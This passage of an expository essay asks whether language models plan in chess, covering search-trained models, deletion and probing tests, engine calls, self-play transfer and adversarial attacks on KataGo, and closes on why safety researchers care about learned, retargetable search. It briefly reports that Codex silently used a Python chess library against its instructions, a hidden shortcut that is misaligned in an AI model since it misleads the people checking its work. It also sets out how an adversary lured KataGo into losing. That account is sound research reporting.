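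Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried to teach search directly. They trained a model on Stockfish searches that a program had turned into English, including alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line once it can't beat one already found. They compared this model with a baseline trained on another language model's successful answers. After reinforcement learning, the search-trained model made legal moves less often (67% against 73%), its legal moves had a lower average rank (0.53 against 0.60), and its reasoning scored lower (2.3 against 4.2). It was about as good as the baseline at picking the best or worst of five moves, and better at listing a piece's legal moves.

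The likely reason is that most of the text consisted of stock phrases. When the researchers trained a small model on these searches, it predicted 71% of the words and symbols in new examples with near certainty, compared with 24% for the whole lines. The model could learn to imitate the wording of a search without learning much about which moves are good. MAV's trees contained little besides positions, moves and values, all of which MAV could predict before it learned to search. The poor result for verbal search is therefore stronger evidence against this way of teaching it than against written search in general.

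### Two views and their predictions

One view is that a model writing out moves, replies and a choice is planning in the ordinary sense, as a person is when analysing a position on paper. If so, longer thinking should help, especially in positions where the first idea is wrong. Changing the analysis should also change the move. For example, if someone edited the text to give Black a good reply to the planned sacrifice, the model should look for another move.

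The opposing view is that the model settles on a move first and then imitates the form of analysis. If so, longer analysis should make little difference to the quality of play, and editing the analysis should rarely change the move. Researchers should also be able to read the move from the model's activations before the analysis begins.

A third possibility is that writing could help just by giving the model more computation, since each extra token brings another forward pass, even if the words mean nothing. In that case, longer text would improve the moves, but changing its content would not affect them. Checking whether longer thinking improves the moves is therefore a poor test of planning by itself.

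### Longer thinking

Longer thinking helps in games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The model made optimal moves 76% of the time at low reasoning effort and 92% at high effort, where it wrote about five times as much text. In *LLM CHESS*, raising the effort from low to high improved results by up to 20% against an opponent that moved at random.

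*LLM CHESS* also tested another way to use more computation. Several low-effort copies of OpenAI's o4-mini each proposed a move, and a medium-effort copy made the final choice. This did slightly better than medium effort alone with three proposals and slightly worse with five, which suggests that longer analysis does more than give a model several chances to guess.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that text can help without being a plan. The researchers trained small transformers from random weights to find routes through mazes. Some learned to write only the route. Others learned to write the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the route. A third group trained on shuffled examples, in which each maze came with the search steps for a different maze.

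On one type of maze, the models solved 10.0% with no steps, 79.9% with correct steps and 83.3% with shuffled steps. On a more open, cave-like type, they solved 56.2% with correct steps and 89.1% with shuffled steps. How much the models wrote had little to do with how much searching a maze required, except on the kind of maze they had trained on, where the correlation was a moderate 0.40.

If a model does better when it writes out its analysis, that doesn't prove it uses what it wrote. But shuffled examples teach a model to ignore the content of the steps, so they don't show that models trained on correct steps ignore it too. Unlike chess, mazes and Sokoban also have no opponent.

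### Changing the text

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in a board game. The researchers used the same version of four-in-a-row as van Opheusden's study of human players, partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. They extracted the moves and replies that 14 models had considered in 9,696 pieces of written reasoning. Models that considered more of them tended to win more. One of the 14, gpt-oss-120b, also won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights.

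The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning by three models, gave them the remaining text and had them choose again:

| Deleted text | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

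Deleting the analysis of the chosen move changed many of the models' moves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they had settled on a move before writing. But the lines that look most like planning, with replies and further moves, had little effect on the choice. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the models' moves from the extracted trees. For every model, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the moves better than one that worked back from the deepest positions by minimax.

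They conclude that the models write deep look-ahead but do not act on it. The deletions may understate how much the look-ahead affects the move. Suppose a model follows a line for several moves, finds that it wins, and then writes that the first move is strong. Deleting the line afterwards leaves that assessment in place, so the model plays the same move even though the line led to the choice. A better test would change the line before the model writes its assessment. The large effect in the third row is also ambiguous, because that deletion removes both the recommendation of the move and the reasons for it.

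Even on the researchers' interpretation, the models compare moves only by their immediate results. That meets a modest definition of planning, but choosing moves this way would often fail in chess, where a move that looks good at first may lose to a reply two moves later.

In chess, text can influence a model without helping it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on 50 endgame puzzles, along with explanations written by GPT-4.1-mini. When the model was given a short explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move was among its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. Explanations of the right puzzle, with the moves removed, made no reliable difference. GPT-4.1-mini is a weak player that made legal moves only about half the time, so its explanations may have contained little worth using. Qwen was also reading another model's text,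 which is not quite the same as relying on its own analysis.

### When does the model decide?

Models make some decisions before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would make a tool call, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the other choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new decision.

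How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easy questions a probe could read the final answer early in the reasoning, well before the text revealed it, while on harder questions the answer emerged as the reasoning went on. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could detect almost nothing about a model's decision during the first three quarters of its reasoning, but could read the decision almost perfectly at the end.

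A probe may also detect only the word a model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe's score for the final answer rose from chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 0.857 one token before. A late rise like the one in *Why2Speak* therefore doesn't show exactly when the model decided.

If chess works the same way, both views could be right about different moves. A model probably doesn't need text to recapture a queen, and its written analysis may not affect that choice. In a difficult position, where its first choice is often wrong, the analysis could more often change which move it plays.

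### What self-play might do to the text

Self-play rewards a model for winning, not for writing accurate analysis, so the model could play better while its text became less meaningful. Valmeekam and colleagues saw a similar change in the model trained on correct steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved 89% of the cave-like mazes, up from 56%, but the share of its solutions with valid search steps fell from 81% to 43%.

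The written analysis could also become more accurate without becoming more useful. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained one version of their model on best moves. During reinforcement learning, the share of its mentioned moves that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, while its reasoning stopped matching the moves it chose.

A model that started from random weights could not write its analysis in English. If it could write extra tokens before each move, though, it might develop a private notation for positions and replies. Researchers could not judge that notation by reading it, so they would have to change the tokens and see how this affected its moves.

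## How does planning differ from calling a chess engine?

A model that plans works out where its moves lead, while a model that calls a chess engine has another program do this and passes on the answer. The two can produce identical games, but an experimenter can usually tell them apart because a tool call leaves a record and is easy to block. The distinction is harder to draw when chess software is part of the model, checks its moves, or was written by the model.

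### What happens in a tool call

When a language model sends Morphy's problem to Stockfish and repeats the answer, the search that compares the moves happens entirely in Stockfish, not in the model's weights or its written analysis.

A model that calls a chess engine still needs the skill to recognise that an engine would help and to pass on the position and the answer without errors. But someone who barely knows the rules could do the same, and would then play as well as Stockfish. If the experimenter secretly replaced Stockfish with a weaker engine, the model's rating would fall.

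A language model only produces text, so it can't call a chess engine unless other software acts on what it writes. In the simplest version of the thought experiment, the only such software is the referee, which would treat a request for Stockfish as an illegal move.

Models with access to more tools need closer checks for whether they call a chess engine. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, studied chess engines written by Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands). Both agents save transcripts of each tool call and its result, which an experimenter can search for any use of chess engines or libraries.

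Instructions alone may not keep a model from using outside help. When researchers asked Codex for a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, its early drafts silently used a Python chess library to generate the moves and used CSS only to draw the board. They look for such shortcuts by reading the code and searching for imported libraries. Removing engines from the machine and blocking the network is safer, and the logs can then be used to confirm that nothing got through.

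### A chess network inside a language model

These precautions would not separate Queen, the grandmaster-strength language model, from its chess software, because Queen contains a Leela network. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by joining a general language model with 3 billion weights to a Leela network with 240 million. Leela processes the position, and extra layers let the language model use Leela's activations as it writes each token. Queen doesn't request a move from Leela, so a log of tool calls would be empty. But the activations include those of Leela's last layer, from which Leela computes its move, so Queen could probably learn to work out Leela's move from them.

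Leela's weights stayed fixed during training. The extra layers first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which squares a knight attacks, both in the current position and after up to eight given moves. The model then learned from about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1,782. After that came seven rounds of the following process:

1. The model names three promising moves in a position and writes an analysis of the position after each one.
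2. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
3. The first model trains on these combined explanations, so that it can later write something similar without analysing the three positions separately.

This resembles AlphaZero's training, with written explanations in place of visit counts, but it relies on Stockfish throughout. If all three moves are poor, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them. If an analysis contains a mistake, the process starts again from that position. A combined explanation is kept only if Stockfish rates its line above the model's original one.

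Queen's rating rose to 2,697, though it fell in one round and each rating is based on only 32 games. The Leela network alone is still stronger, so adding the language model produced explanations but did not improve play.

To see how much the model depended on Leela, the researchers trained a version that received the board as text instead. Right after the stage with GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, its rating was 514, the rating a model gets for losing every game. A version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board also got 514, so having Leela attached was not enough. The language model had to learn how to use it.

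Nobody has tested the final model without Leela, so we don't know how much of its strength still depends on that network. Queen gets its board input through Leela, so removing Leela would be an unfair test. A better comparison would run the text version through all seven rounds.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen merely copies Leela's move and then generates a justification for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal good moves, Queen chose differently from Leela 53.8% of the time. They take this as a sign that Queen selects its own moves. The evidence is weak, because when several moves are almost equally good, small copying errors are enough to change the choice. A more informative test would use positions where Leela is wrong and check whether Queen's analysis leads it to the right move.

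Queen's moves are also more reliable than the lines it gives to support them. In 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 66.6% of the time. In about 30% of positions, it recommended a sound first move but made a serious mistake later in the line, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A later mistake doesn't always undermine the first move, but we would expect this gap if Queen often got good moves from Leela without working out what follows.

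### Programs the model writes itself

A model that is allowed to run code could write its own chess engine instead of calling an existing one. Acher and Jézéquel's coding agents produced 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, without any instructions about how a chess engine works. Acher and Jézéquel classified 27 of the 29 engines in their main group as written from scratch. The strongest, a Java program by Claude Code, was rated about 2,096 in games against engines of known strength.

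The agents had clearly learned from writing about chess programming, though they didn't copy existing programs. For example, 11 engines skip a line of captures if even winning a queen would not make it good enough. They all set the margin at 9 to 9.5 pawns, in line with the Chess Programming Wiki. A model that started from random weights and learned only chess could not write such a program, because it would not know a programming language.

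Writing an engine takes much more understanding than calling Stockfish, because whoever writes it has to know how a search works and fix the program when it fails. But once the engine is running, it chooses moves without the language model. In AlphaZero, people wrote the search, and the program learned to judge positions through self-play. When a language model writes an engine, it writes both the search and the code that judges positions, and both run outside its weights during the game.

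A chess engine's rating is a poor measure of how well the language model that wrote it can plan. Codex translated a Java engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the same design. The Rust version was rated 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404, although the model's ability to plan a chess move was the same in both cases. Acher and Jézéquel attribute the difference to COBOL's lower speed.

A language model can also write code for only the rules of a game and leave the search to a standard program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules and records of five matches. The model wrote code that lists the legal moves, updates the position and recognises the end of the game. Automatic tests compared this code with the match records, and the model corrected any errors. Monte Carlo tree search then used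 the code to run 1,000 simulations per move. The search with this code beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in all five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a similar result with OpenAI models. In Connect Four, the search program won 29 games and lost 1 against the same model playing directly. The models knew the rules well enough to program them, but used them much less effectively when choosing moves. Knowing what each move does is only part of planning, and the program did the other part, searching through possible moves to choose one.

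The search also depends on having the right rules. Aguilar Martín left one rule out of a game's description, and the models didn't work it out from examples of play. Code without the rule could pass every test on randomly played games, because the rule decided only 2.5% of them. But the rule decided about half of well-played games. A search using the incomplete code scored 40% against one using the full rules, compared with the 50% expected if they were equally strong.

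Some programs can play well without searching. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for 16 one-player games. The programs played without calling a language model and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The researchers didn't try this with two-player games, which they say often require a search during play.

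The imagined experiment should also ban engines that the model writes itself, and the simplest way to enforce this is not to let the model run code. The model could still write out a search as text, as MAV does, but it would then have to produce each position and evaluation itself.

### A checker that rejects bad moves

Software can also help without suggesting a move. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a public chess contest. They had the model write a program that checks whether a move is legal. After repeated corrections, every move in their tests of chess and 144 other games was legal. This help is harmless in the imagined experiment because the checker only applies the rules, as the referee does.

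Tang, who trained KinGPT, tested a checker that also evaluated whether a move was good. RedPajama 3B, a general language model, had to find the best move in checkmate puzzles. If it gave an illegal move, the checker rejected it and listed the legal ones. If the move was legal but not good enough by Stockfish's evaluation, the checker reported this and listed the other legal moves.

| RedPajama 3B | Best move found | Legal move found |
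|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| Up to ten attempts, no feedback | 2.0% | 50.8% |
| Up to ten attempts with the checker | 21.2% | 95.3% |

The model scored 1.2% with one attempt and 21.2% with feedback and up to ten attempts. Ten attempts without feedback gave only 2.0%, so the extra attempts alone explain little of the rise. But feedback makes guessing much more effective. In one of Tang's examples, the model's first move is legal but wrong, and the checker lists 32 other moves. If only one of them is correct, a program trying nine different moves from the list at random would find it 28% of the time. The model's 21.2% therefore isn't evidence that it learned anything about chess from the feedback.

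ChessGPT, which had already trained on chess, did better without the checker's feedback. Its base version found the best move within ten attempts in 58.7% of positions without feedback and 33.8% with it. In both conditions, an answer counted as correct if any of the ten attempts was right, so the model never had to decide which of its moves was best. A chess player has to make that decision before moving, and here Stockfish did that part of the planning.

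Tang concludes that combining a general model with a checker can be cheaper and more flexible than training the model on chess. That may be true for someone who wants a reliable system, although in chess, using Stockfish directly would be simpler still. But this conclusion doesn't show whether the language model can plan.

### Can a tool be part of the thinker?

Some philosophers would object to drawing the line at the model's weights. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside. One example is the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so Clark and Chalmers count the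 on-screen rotation as part of the player's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He looks things up in it as readily as other people use their memory. They say that Otto believes what is in the notebook even before he looks, because it is reliably available and guides what he does.

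On this view, a language model that always has Stockfish available could be part of a larger system that plans. Queen is a better candidate, since its Leela network is involved in every token it writes. A model's own written analysis is also a good candidate for part of such a system, because the model writes it and then uses it, as Otto does with his notebook.

Adams and Aizawa reply that multiplying with pencil and paper uses different mental abilities from multiplying in one's head. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", treating something as part of a thinking process merely because it is connected to one. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a response to them, repeats their joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

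The experiment doesn't require us to settle this dispute. A language model and Stockfish together can plan, whether or not we call Stockfish part of a mind. But the experiment is meant to show what the model learned from self-play, and Stockfish could search just as well before the training began. To make a claim about the model's own ability, we therefore need to test it without Stockfish. Such a test is compatible with Clark and Chalmers's view, since they accept that the abilities a person can take anywhere are interesting in their own right.

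If the model still plays well without Stockfish, it has the ability itself. If it plays badly, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that had Stockfish in every training game might never have needed to learn to calculate. The experimenter should therefore withhold the engine during both training and testing.

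## What would such a result show about abilities beyond chess?

If a language model reached master strength through self-play alone, and tests showed that it compared lines of play before moving, we would learn a lot about chess and self-play but little about whether the model plans elsewhere. Training on games often improves small language models at mathematics and logic, but most of the improvement seems to come from learning to reason in writing, and only a small part from anything specific to search.

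### Three conclusions and what each needs

People could draw three conclusions from a successful experiment, and they need different evidence:

- "The model plans in chess" needs evidence that the model compares alternatives and that the comparison affects its move. Tests outside chess are irrelevant.
- "Self-play can produce planning" also needs evidence that the model did not plan before the training and had no search to copy during it. One clean run from random weights would be enough, since the claim is only that this can happen.
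- "The model plans in general" needs tests on unfamiliar problems that are hard to solve without comparing consequences. It also needs a control model that spent as long training on something else.

If a model was pretrained on text, it is harder to show that self-play taught it to plan. Hwang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning only amplifies what the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, self-play might bring out planning that the model had already learned from text.

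General planning is easiest to test in a pretrained model. A network trained from random weights on chess moves alone would provide the most evidence about self-play but the least about general ability, because it couldn't process questions about anything else. Researchers could teach it a second game and check whether it learns faster than a new network, but that is a much weaker test.

### Why chess is a favourable case

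The rules of chess determine the position after any sequence of moves, so a player can work it out without error. In most practical work the effects of an action are uncertain, and small errors in prediction add up over a long plan.

Both chess players also see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with a jack, a queen and a king, each player sees only one card. Each has paid one chip to play, and a bet costs one more. Suppose the opponent bets and the player holds the queen. If $p$ is the chance that the opponent has the jack, calling the bet is worth

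$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$

chips on average, while folding loses 1. Calling is better if $p$ is above a quarter. The player can't see $p$ and has to estimate how often this opponent bluffs with a jack.

Finally, a chess game ends in a clear result, and AlphaZero could lose millions of practice games without harming anyone. Someone who plans a merger or a clinical trial gets few attempts and may never find out whether another plan would have worked better. A model could therefore be very good at comparing chess moves and still plan badly where it has no reliable way to judge the outcomes.

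### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether self-play helps with other tasks. It trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote some reasoning before each action, and the only reward was the result of the game. Training used no search and none of the mathematics and science questions on which the models were later tested.

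The games are not equally fair to both players, which makes the raw result misleading. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average $b$ of the results for each game and each side, and trained on the difference:

$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell. A chess model that learned by self-play could also stop writing analysis before it had learned to use it.

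The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger language model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
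| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all in base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions. The Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained only 1.4. Self-play may mostly have taught the base models to work through a problem before answering, which other kinds of training also teach.

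Liu and colleagues can reasonably reply that the kind of opponent matters. Training against a fixed opponent also rewards orderly reasoning, but it helped less than self-play, and training against a random opponent made the models collapse. This still doesn't show that the models learned to plan. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did, and a hand of Kuhn poker ends after two or three actions, which leaves very little to look ahead to.

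The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label the kinds of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The case-by-case result is the most suggestive of planning, because working through cases is close to comparing alternatives. But mathematicians also work case by case, and the labels don't show that the model learned the habit from games or that the habit caused the higher scores.

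### Learning from records of a search

Molfetta and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to reason from a search that it didn't run. They trained MuZero-like programs by self-play on Connect Four and three other small board games. The language model took no part in the self-play. A converter turned the programs' searches into short texts that describe the chosen move, sometimes an alternative, and what follows from them.

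In the most successful method, the language model answered from the board alone, while a fixed teacher model also saw the text about the search. At each token, training reduced

$$\sum_u q(u)\log\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}$$

where $p(u)$ is the student's probability for token $u$ and $q(u)$ is the teacher's. The student learned to continue its own answer as if it had seen the search.

In the control condition, a simple program with fixed rules of thumb and no search supplied the moves and explanations. The training method was otherwise the same.

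| Model | Maths: before / control / search | Unseen games won: before / control / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 | 15% / 35% / 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 | 45% / 45% / 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 | 53.7% / 55.8% / 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 45% / 50% / 50% |

With search records, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 12.5 points in mathematics and won three times as many unseen games. But the control without search gained 9.8 points in mathematics. In the other three models, search records beat the control in mathematics by at most 0.4 points.

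Search records made a clearer difference in unseen games, where three of the four models did 7 to 10 percentage points better with them than with the control. This is some evidence that the models learned a way of choosing moves that carries over to new games. It is much weaker evidence that they learned something useful for mathematics. The two conditions used different positions, so search may not explain the whole difference.

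### More games, and a control without games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) expanded the SPIRAL approach. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games, and a second model independently programmed the rules of each one as a check. With the three original games and their variants, this gave 336 versions. The student models first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it played against itself, and then trained by self-play.

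Imitating a large model's reasoning about games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play added another 2.4 points, bringing it to 64.9. A control that imitated the same large model on ordinary reasoning problems reached 60.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was about games. In the other three models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

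When the researchers trained the model only on the moves, without the reasoning, its average fell from 45.5 to 28.8. A pretrained chess model that learned to write only moves might similarly lose some of its other abilities.

Logical deduction improved most from imitation, by 28.5 points. Tracking objects and positions improved by 18.9, mathematics by 13.2 and knowledge by 6.7. The skills that the games exercise most therefore improved most. With the same number of training games, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. Chess, however deep, is a single game, so it may teach general skills poorly.

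### Cases where transfer fails

Some studies found no transfer to certain subjects. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained a model on small versions of Sokoban and Tetris. The model improved at other games and at Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, but not at school mathematics or database queries. The average score of Li and colleagues' Mistral-Nemo model fell slightly, from 43.1 to 42.7, after training on the three SPIRAL games.

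How a model learns a game can matter as much as which game it learns. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on simple visual games improved mathematics, while supervised training on the same Snake data lowered scores by 9.7% in mathematical reasoning and 12.7% in geometry. In Liu's ChessArena project, chess training improved Qwen3-8B's results on a mathematics contest and logic puzzles, apparently because of the reinforcement learning. The earlier supervised chess training may have made the model worse at some programming tests.

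Transfer is uneven outside games as well. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt programming. In *GlyphBench* (2026), however, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 mostly single-player games. It then scored 63.48% on a set of new reasoning problems, higher than the same model scored after training on mathematics or code. Those problems come from puzzle generators, so they may resemble games more than most real work does.

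A model can also improve overall while losing part of what planning requires. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on puzzles and found that it could solve more of the hard mathematics problems when given many attempts. But after standard reinforcement learning, the model calculated and checked for longer and was less likely to backtrack from an approach that had failed. An extra reward for novelty preserved some of the backtracking and improved transfer. In chess, a player who rarely abandons a bad line would gain little from considering alternatives.

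### Long work outside games

Language models have already done long multi-step work, so no chess experiment is needed to show that they can. The coding agents that Acher and Jézéquel studied in 2026 wrote whole chess engines, most of them from scratch. A working engine needs several parts that fit together, including code for the rules, a search and a way to score positions.

This ability doesn't depend on being good at chess. *LLM CHESS* found in 2025 that models known for mathematics and programming played poorly against engines, although the best models have since become much stronger. The self-play experiment could add information about where planning comes from. The coding agents had learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about chess programming, whereas a model that learned only from its own games would have had no human reasoning to imitate.

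### Holes in superhuman Go programs

Even within one game, a program that plans can have surprising gaps. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play and uses a tree search like AlphaZero's. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict that copy's replies.

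The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically gives itself a 99% chance of winning until just before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Each of the last two figures comes from 50 games. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move and lost to human amateurs, so it didn't win by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

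Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the same search setting.
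- They built a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. An adversary beat it in 78% of games.

Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to exploit a mistake that all the copies make. Two copies with the same blind spot would still split their games evenly, which complicates Liu and colleagues' argument for self-play. They point out that their model kept winning about half of its games against a recent copy, while a model trained against Gemini learned to exploit that opponent.

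KataGo's defeats would show that it doesn't plan only if planning meant checking every possibility, which nobody can do in Go. KataGo certainly searches, because people wrote its search, but like AlphaZero's, that search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, thousands of simulations can repeat the same mistake. A commenter on the forum post *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggested that the attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect.

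So a weakness like this shows that a system's knowledge is less general than its results suggest, but it doesn't prove that the system isn't planning. A beginner can learn to count the empty points around a ring of any shape, while KataGo needed new training for each variation and still failed on the next one. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions another example, a Go program that often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

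Wang and colleagues note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so a self-taught chess model might not have a weakness this severe. But we could not tell from its rating, because ratings measure average results against ordinary opponents. KataGo's ratings were superhuman even while it had its weakness.

### Why safety researchers care about learned search

A search needs a goal, so some AI safety researchers want to know whether networks learn to search. If a network had a general search procedure and stored its goal separately, the goal could differ from the one its developers intended. Researchers might also be able to find the goal and replace it, which they call retargeting the search.

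In a post about his study with colleagues, Jenner wrote that the usual safety reasons for interest in learned search apply to networks with a compact, explicit representation of their goal, and he thinks Leela is unlikely to have one. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess knowledge. It might not represent the goal of winning anywhere, because a network can prefer moves that lead to attacks and safe kings without separately representing that these help it win.

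He called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". He estimated that about 10% of his motivation was to get an example of learned search to study, another 10% was to find out whether such search arises naturally, and about 35% was to practise understanding complex algorithms inside networks. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and interesting. He was still fairly enthusiastic about research on such algorithms, but doubted that a vague understanding of them would be directly useful for safety.

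A self-taught language model could be more informative than Leela on this point if it started from a pretrained model, because people could give it a new goal in words. They could ask it to help its opponent checkmate it, much like the help-mate test that p.b. proposed for Leela, but without retraining. If it did this well, and interventions showed that it was comparing lines of play by the new goal, its search would be closer to the retargetable kind.

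The Go results raise a more immediate safety concern, which doesn't depend on how a network represents its goals. Tseng and colleagues warn that making a system better on average may not make it reliable in the worst case, even with extra defences. Their defences failed even in Go, which has fixed rules and few ways to attack, so they expect the problem to be harder in the open-ended settings where people use language models.
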